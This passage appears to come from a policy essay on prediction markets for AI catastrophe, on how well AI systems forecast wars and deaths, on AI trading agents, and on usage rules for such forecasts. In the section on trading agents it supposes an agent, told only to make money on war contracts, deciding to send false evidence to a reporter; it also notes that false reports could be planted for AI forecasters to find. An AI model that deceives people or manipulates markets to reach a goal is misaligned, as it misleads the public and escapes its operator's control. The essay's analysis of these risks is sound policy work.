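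Other work on AI insurance is sceptical that the price alone would do much. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that catastrophe bonds are expensive, because investors must put up the full sum in advance, and argues that they can't replace setting standards and auditing companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) doubts that insurers would build an institution solely to price and reduce catastrophic AI risks. It suggests encouraging the leading AI companies to insure one another, as nuclear power operators do, so that each has a reason to monitor the others.

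### Paying for agreement

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that never needs to learn what happened. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each one, the market ends with a fixed probability. The final forecast then takes the place of the outcome in Hanson's logarithmic scoring rule. Someone who moved the forecast from q to q' receives

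b [r ln(q'/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q')/(1 − q))]

where r is the final forecast and b sets the stakes. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead, so they gain nothing by misleading.

With b at $100, a forecaster who raises the chance of extinction from 5% to 20% gains about $14 if the final forecast is 20% and loses about $9 if it is 5%. Scoring against the final forecast rewards honesty because the last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts and so should know more than anyone before.

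The proof requires rational traders with a common prior, meaning they would all give the same probability if they had the same information. *Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that without a common prior the design no longer guarantees truthful answers. This is a serious problem for forecasts about AI, because people have often read the same arguments and still disagree widely. A forecaster who expects the next ten people to be sceptics does best by giving a sceptical answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares these markets to a bubble, since nothing outside them anchors the price.

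Manifold has tried a simpler version, in which traders bet on the median answer to the next survey of AI researchers. Traders will be alive to collect their winnings, and the answer will be easy to check. But a trader who is certain that AI will kill everyone should still bet on 5% if they expect researchers to give that answer.

### What company staff could do

Contracts on survivable incidents can be settled, so the incentive condition, n(q' − q) > c, applies to them. An engineer might bet on a $100 million accident and then cause it by disabling a safeguard. Most staff of a leading AI company would lose more than they gained from such a bet, because they own shares in the company. Suppose an engineer holds $1 million in shares and buys 100,000 "yes" contracts at 20 cents each. If the accident cut the share price by a fifth, the engineer would gain $80,000 on the contracts and lose $200,000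 on the shares. Contractors and hackers who own no shares would not face this loss.

Concealment is a more realistic worry. An incident can be concealed just by delaying a report or calling it a software bug, so c is small, and shareholders already gain from silence. "No" contracts would add to that gain. Manifold had a question on whether an AI would escape control in 2026 and cause more than $100 million in damage, and one trader asked whether earlier incidents that came to light later would count. Allowing plenty of time for late discoveries reduces the payoff from hiding an accident until January, but it keeps traders' money tied up.

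The Anthropic contract was much easier to influence. A few people at the company could decide to pause training, and others would know before the public did. Any of them who bought 50,000 "yes" contracts at 40 cents would have made $30,000 from a pause. Nobody has shown that any employee traded on it. An exchange should not list such a contract unless it can identify the company's staff and exclude them.

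Insider trades could still reveal something useful, because staff see test results and near-accidents that outsiders don't. Hanson's defence of insider trading is stronger here than for military secrets, since a leak about an unsafe model doesn't endanger an aircrew as a leak about a raid does. But with so few traders, a jump from 20% to 40% could come from a worried engineer or from somebody betting $50 on a hunch. A trader who has bought "yes" also gains if colleagues fail to fix the fault. An employee who goes to a regulator instead can describe the fault, which a trade doesn't reveal.

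Companies could instead ask their staff for anonymous, unpaid forecasts of serious incidents and publish the results. That would reveal some of the same knowledge without rewarding anyone for an accident. An outside body would have to run the poll, or staff might not believe it was anonymous.

Outsiders could manipulate the present markets very cheaply. A company that wanted to look safe could buy "no", and a campaign group could buy "yes". Profiting from 1,000 deaths is as repugnant here as it is with a fire or a flood, but a bet that pays the pessimist first is much less offensive, because the optimist gets the larger payment only if everyone survives.

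The CFTC's test would not restrict most of these contracts, since AI catastrophe is not one of the listed activities. It would apply to contracts that settle on a crime, a terrorist attack or a war, such as one on an AI-run cyberattack or on a terrorist's use of AI to make a virus. A contract on $1 billion of damage from any AI incident would probably not "involve" unlawful activity, even if a criminal attack was the most likely cause. If a US exchange listed the pause contract, the CFTC could still challenge it as easy to manipulate. The Senate's DEATH BETS Act refers to an individual's death, so it may not cover a contract on a death toll of 1,000.

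### Racing and fatalism

A published forecast could affect how fast companies build AI. The one to worry about is probably the chance that a rival will slow down, not the chance of catastrophe itself. Suppose a company values pausing alongside its rival at 10, pausing alone at −10 and racing at 4 whatever the rival does. If the chance that the rival will pause is s, pausing is better when

10s − 10(1 − s) > 4, so s > 0.7

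In a hypothetical race between two AI companies, one keeps racing if the published market price of a pause is 40 cents but pauses if it is 75 cents. If its rival reasons the same way, the higher forecast helps bring about the pause it predicted. A trader who pushed the price down could therefore help keep both companies racing. The payoffs in this example are invented, and a company that cared more about winning would take a rival's pause as a chance to get ahead. Real companies also have better sources of information than Polymarket, including each other's executives.

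People can become alarmed about the odds of an AI catastrophe without a prediction market. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, published a resignation post, and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic over figures of 10%, 20% and higher, and reports that the question of why companies were building the technology had reached lawmakers and investors. This is evidence of fear and political attention, but finding out whether people also became fatalistic would take a study that followed the same people for months. Fatalism seems most likely when someone publishes a frightening number without saying what would lower the risk.

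### Whether the public should have a number

The case for publishing forecasts of an AI catastrophe is strong. AI companies are risking everyone's lives, and many of the people who understand the technology best put the chance of disaster at 5% or more. Voters can't judge whether governments should restrict the companies if only insiders know these estimates. Researchers had been circulating them for years before September 2026, when the public learned of them through social media posts that mixed different questions together.

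Critics can reply that the estimates are too unreliable to publish, because they range from 0.38% to 25% depending on the group and the question, and nobody can check a forecaster's record on extinction. But even a 0.38% chance of killing about 8 billion people amounts to some 30 million expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of spending on safety. It wouldn't by itself justify halting AI, which could also save lives.

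A government statistics office or an independent institute could publish the estimates every year, with the definition, the date, the spread of answers and a separate figure for each group. It should also ask each group what would reduce the risk and by how much. The reasons for giving the public this information don't justify a betting market, because extinction contracts would produce worse estimates than the surveys do.

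## AI systems as forecasters of wars, attacks and deaths

Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments take weeks or months. An AI system can estimate the chance of a war, an attack or a leader's death in minutes, without a market, volunteers or prize money. As of late 2026, the best systems forecast general events about as well as expert humans. There is much less evidence on how well they forecast wars, and hardly any on individual deaths.

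### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster needs a question with a deadline and exact terms, just as a market does. In Good Judgment Open's *Will the US' national military forces attempt to execute a military strike* (2026), for example, the target is Iran, the deadline is 26 December 2026, and the weapon has to go off on or over Iranian territory. A strike by the CIA or a cyberattack alone doesn't count.

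*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a fairly typical system. A language model reads the question, searches the web, and writes down a probability, the evidence on each side and the points it can't settle, which suggest what to search for next. It can repeat this up to ten times before submitting a forecast. If the question comes from a prediction market, the model also sees the current price.

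Metaculus uses a simpler method for its own bots. One program collects news, and a prompt instructs the model to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each outcome before giving a probability. The prompt also states that the world usually changes slowly.

Murphy's system works through each question five times from scratch, because different searches turn up different evidence. If the five attempts give 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 60%, their average is 26% and their median is 20%. Averaging the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), gives 23%. Each method treats the 60% the same way whether the fifth attempt misread a page or found a vital report that the others missed.

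The last step is calibration, which corrects a forecast using the system's record. If events that the system put at 80% have happened only 70% of the time, the operator lowers its 80% forecasts. Murphy found no clear gain from this step with his strongest model. His system never submits a figure below 2% or above 98%, which limits how much a confident mistake can hurt its score. But Hanson wanted terrorism futures to separate one-in-a-thousand risks from one-in-a-million risks, and this system would give about 2% for both.

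Researchers usually score the results with the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), an AI had to forecast on 11 June whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June. It answered 20%, and the question settled as "no", so it scored

(0.20 − 0)² = 0.04

If the meeting had happened, the 20% forecast would have scored (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. ForecastBench, the best-known test of AI forecasters, converts the average Brier score B into an index, 100 × (1 − √B), on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and always answering 50% gets 50.

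### How accurate they are

According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on an index of forecasting accuracy in the autumn of 2026, and the best AI system scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special preparation scored just over 61. The equivalent Brier scores are about 0.097 for the superforecasters and about 0.138 for the public.

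The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, had extrapolated the trend and expected AI to catch up with superforecasters in November 2026 (*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*). In July it reported that AI had probably reached parity (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). A system from the company Cassi ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often need judgement about one-off events.

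The weakness of this comparison is that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answer different ones today. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but the institute accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human benchmark has been frozen for two years. The company has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is fair.

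Metaculus gives its professional forecasters and the bots the same questions at the same time, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. The score compares the probability each team gave the outcome that occurred. A score of −20 means, roughly, that the professionals typically gave that outcome 61% when the bots gave it 50%.

| Season | Score of the top bots against the professionals |
|---|---|
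| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) points out in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap was far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Combining more bots didn't help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weak ones dragged it down. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents also held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, in August.

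Market prices are harder to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August had clearly beaten the market price it was given, after correcting for the number of tests. Even Cassi's system and the superforecasters only came close. *Do Your Own Research* found that hiding the price worsened leading models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075, more than the gap between superforecasters and the public on ForecastBench. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents' probabilities followed the betting market almost perfectly, and all four picked the same result in 92% of matches.

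This weakens the argument that governments can ban war markets and ask an AI instead, because some of the AI's accuracy comes from the market. The Metaculus results suggest that good bots can do well without a crowd forecast to copy, but a bot that searches the web may still find a market price for a similar question.

### Why tests on past events mislead

Testing an AI's forecasts on past wars is faster than waiting for new ones. But the outcomes may be in the model's training data, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns, and the model may also find them when it searches.

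El Lahib, Xia and colleagues searched Google for evidence on 393 old Metaculus questions, limiting results to pages from before each question opened (*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, 2026). For 41% of the questions, at least one returned page revealed the answer. One question, opened in 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of the two countries' conflicts that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war. In other cases, an old page linked to a recent headline.

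They then gave a model evidence for 93 questions with leaks. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no search. With pages that strongly hinted at the answer or stated it, the score improved to 0.108. A test that lets in such pages could therefore make a forecaster barely better than a coin flip look about as good as a superforecaster.

An AI tested on questions that have already settled may be shown the answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by 11 July 2025. The AI's summary of search results, written that October, included the fact that both had already done so. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that an early claim that AI had matched superforecasters, with Brier scores of 0.108 and 0.111, also came from settled questions. ForecastBench and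 Metaculus are better evidence because their questions are still open when the AI forecasts.

### What is known about wars

ForecastBench takes some of its questions from ACLED, a database of political violence, but its main score combines them with questions on share prices, economic data and Wikipedia. An AI system that matches human forecasters on that score may therefore not match them on wars.

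*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, only on conflict. The models had to predict whether deaths in one of 22 countries would rise more than 30% above their recent level. They were scored on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a forecaster catches most escalations without raising many false alarms. A simple statistical formula that used recent violence but not the country's identity scored 0.402. Llama scored 0.374, and GPT-4o scored 0.333, which is what answering "yes" every time would score.

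The models' predictions seemed to follow countries' reputations. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven conflicts that get little English-language coverage, such as Myanmar's. GPT-4o predicted none in 120 cases from Israel, Iran, Poland and Belarus, so it missed all five escalations that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. These models received only the country and the dates, so the result is weak evidence about a late-2026 system that reads the news. But when Nemkova added three months of data on violent events, GPT-4o's score fell to 0.168.

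Scores for conflict forecasts should also be compared with the base rate. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) uses 310 similar cases from five countries, in which violence escalated 21% of the time. Answering 21% every time would give a Brier score of 0.21 × 0.79, or 0.166. A system that scored 0.16 would look much better than one that always answered 50%, which would score 0.25, but it would show almost no ability to predict when violence escalates.

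The 2026 war with Iran was a cleaner test because it began after the models' training data ended. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave several models the news available at each of 11 points in the crisis and asked 42 questions. On the eve of the February strikes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described an attack as hard to avoid because of the American build-up. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave more weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks and predicted that Washington might well stick to diplomacy. In the first days of the war, the models predicted that the most intense phase would ease within one to eight weeks. In early July, Global Trade Alert (2026), which publishes the forecasts of 14 AI agents every 12 hours, was still estimating when American strikes would stop. Li and colleagues found the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics,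 but one war is not enough evidence to establish how well they forecast.

Companies that sell forecasts offer weaker evidence, because they have a strong incentive to advertise the forecasts they got right. VICO's *Notes on Iran* reports that in January the company's model gave a 58% chance that Israel would strike Iran again in 2026, and Israel did.

A system that reads only public sources can't be expected to predict the date of a well-hidden raid. AI may be more useful for conditional questions that markets handle badly, such as how withdrawing troops would affect a neighbour's stability, because there are no bets to refund if the troops stay. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts Alexander consulted still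 rated the models below the best superforecasters.

### Which harms remain when nobody is paid

An unpaid AI forecast removes the perverse incentive and the insider's profit, though the operator could still use the forecast to trade elsewhere.

Manipulating an AI forecast is cheaper in one respect than manipulating a prediction market, because it doesn't require placing bets. Someone could plant false reports where an AI will find them. A government planning a surprise attack could also announce that talks were going well, and the Geneva example suggests that some models would give this too much weight. An AI's forecast can also reflect insiders' secret information if the AI can see a market where they trade.

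Publishing an AI forecast can still change what people do, as publishing a market price can. Harford worries that a few very powerful companies will control AI forecasting systems, and quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz's point that the surest way to know where people will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. If two rival governments consult similar AI models that overestimate the danger from the same report, each may see a high chance of attack and put its forces on alert. Each alert would then seem to confirm the other government's forecast.

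A private forecast avoids all this but can help an attacker. An officer planning a raid could ask an AI every night how likely the raid looked from public evidence. If the answer jumped from 2% to 20%, the officer could suspect that something had given the plan away, and postpone the raid or create a distraction. The defenders could ask the same question to get a warning, but they couldn't see what the attacker had asked, whereas both sides can see a market price.

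An AI forecast of a death is less repugnant than a bet on one because no stranger profits from the death, but the king of Jordan could still object to a public estimate of his chances of survival.

### AI agents that trade

People also let AI systems bet. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a founder says that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this, so luck is an unlikely explanation for any particular trader, but a more plausible one for the most successful of more than a million accounts. The story also doesn't show that the AI traded on wars.

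The best evidence so far of machines trading on military secrets is an automated account that bet after a suspected insider did, before the American strikes of June 2025. The account may have followed a simple rule and used no AI.

An AI that relies heavily on the market price has little reason to copy an insider's trade. Suppose an insider's buying pushes a contract from 7 to 15 cents. The AI's own research puts the probability at 5%, and it gives the price nine times as much weight as that research. Its estimate rises from about 7% to 14%, still below the new price, so it has no reason to buy. But if the AI publishes its forecasts, readers who see 15% on the market and 14% from the AI may think that two independent sources agree, when a single insider moved both numbers.

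If an agent that watches wallets detects that new accounts making large bets are often right, it predicts that the price will rise further and buys at once. That pushes the price up faster and makes the insider's signal easier for an enemy to see. Programs could do this before language models existed, but an AI can also compare the bets with flight data, local news and social media.

The person who runs an AI agent is the obvious one to hold responsible for its harmful trades. But the operator might say only "make money on war contracts", and the agent might then decide to send false evidence to a reporter, as bettors did to Fabian. American law on market manipulation generally requires intent or recklessness, and the operator may have had neither. The risk of prison doesn't deter software. Lawmakers could restore the deterrent by holding operators liable for their agents' trades and messages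 as if they had made them personally. That works only if the exchange knows who runs each account. Model developers might share the blame if they knew their systems behaved like this and did nothing.

### What companies and platforms allow

Some of OpenAI's rules could apply to such agents. Its *Usage policies*, in a copy hosted by Databricks, prohibit real-money gambling. It is unclear whether that covers Kalshi, a regulated derivatives exchange whose contracts some states regard as gambling. OpenAI also requires customers to get approval before using its models for national security or intelligence. A defence ministry would therefore need approval for a forecasting system, while a newspaper asking the same questions probably wouldn't.

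Anthropic forbids customers to incite or facilitate terrorism. It also restricts surveillance, tracking and profiling, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*. OpenAI prohibits using personal traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, as summarised in ConductAtlas' *Usage policies*. None of these clauses mentions forecasts of an attack or of a named person's death. They would cover someone who asked for the best day to attack a target, and probably someone who tracked a person's movements to predict where to find them. They don't obviously cover a shipping firm that asks how likely a strike is, or a relative who asks whether a politician will survive the year.

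In Li and colleagues' study, leading models gave probabilities that nuclear weapons would be used in the war and that the United States and Israel would target Iran's new leadership. The second forecast comes close to predicting an assassination. The researchers supplied pages of news and asked for analysis, so a blunter question from an anonymous user might get a different response. No published test seems to measure how often models refuse to forecast a named person's death.

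Metaculus has a guideline against questions that reward harmful acts but applies it only loosely to questions about heads of state. Its bots answer the questions it accepts. Its spring tournament included questions on geopolitics and nuclear risks.

### Four possible rules

A company or platform that wanted to limit these forecasts could refuse to make them, answer only in aggregate, restrict access or publish late.

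| Rule | Effect on an attacker | Cost to possible victims |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Has to use another model | Lose the forecast |
| Answer only in aggregate | Gets no target or date | Know the general risk but not when to leave |
| Restrict access | Blocked, unless the attacker is an approved government | Depend on officials to pass on a warning |
| Publish late | Can't react to the published figure in time | Lose short-term warnings |

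The simplest rule is for AI systems to refuse to forecast attacks, but it is also the easiest for attackers to get round, because several capable models are free to download and run privately. Refusals would mostly affect people who use the popular assistants, such as a family near a border or a small charity. The strongest objection to the rule is that it withholds warnings from the people an attack would hurt, many of whom have no analyst to call.

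How much they lose depends on the quality of the forecast. Llama answered "yes" to all 210 neglected cases, which would have been useless as a warning. Nemkova's simple formula caught 34 of the 53 escalations in those countries, though about 83 of its 117 alarms were false. A charity could still use it to decide where to keep spare medicine. The formula needs no language model, so it would remain available if an AI company refused to provide such forecasts.

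**Aggregate answers** keep most of the value for planning. A hospital needs to know the chance of a mass-casualty attack in its region this year, and an attacker learns little from that. But users can work out the details by asking several questions. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of an attack somewhere in the country and a 7% chance of one outside the capital. If the two areas' risks are independent, the chance x of an attack in the capital follows from

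0.90 = 0.93 × (1 − x), so x is about 3%

A company could limit this by rounding its answers or by checking for a series of related questions, which would mean monitoring what users ask.

**Restricted access** would give the detailed forecasts to emergency services, aid agencies and governments. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI argues that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves, but accepts that giving it to any government risks concentrating power. The risk is clear for forecasts, because governments carry out most air strikes and would get better information than the people they might bomb. Restricted forecasts can also go unread, as those from the intelligence agencies' market did, and outsiders can't check their accuracy. Platforms can already restrict access. Metaculus, whose site carries Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026),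 advertises private instances of its platform.

**Late publication** would let the public judge the record of strike forecasts without alarming anyone on the night or telling an air force what the other side expects. Metaculus can impose a similar delay, hiding its forecasts for about three weeks after a question opens, according to a reader's complaint in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. An operator should store each forecast with its date before the outcome is known. Global Trade Alert filled in its forecasts for the first days of the Iran war afterwards, and warns that hindsight may have affected them.

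Delaying publication barely reduces the usefulness of a forecast about next year's wars, but it removes all the warning from a forecast of an attack tonight. Giving emergency services early access could restore some of that warning, because they could tell a town to leave without publishing a probability.
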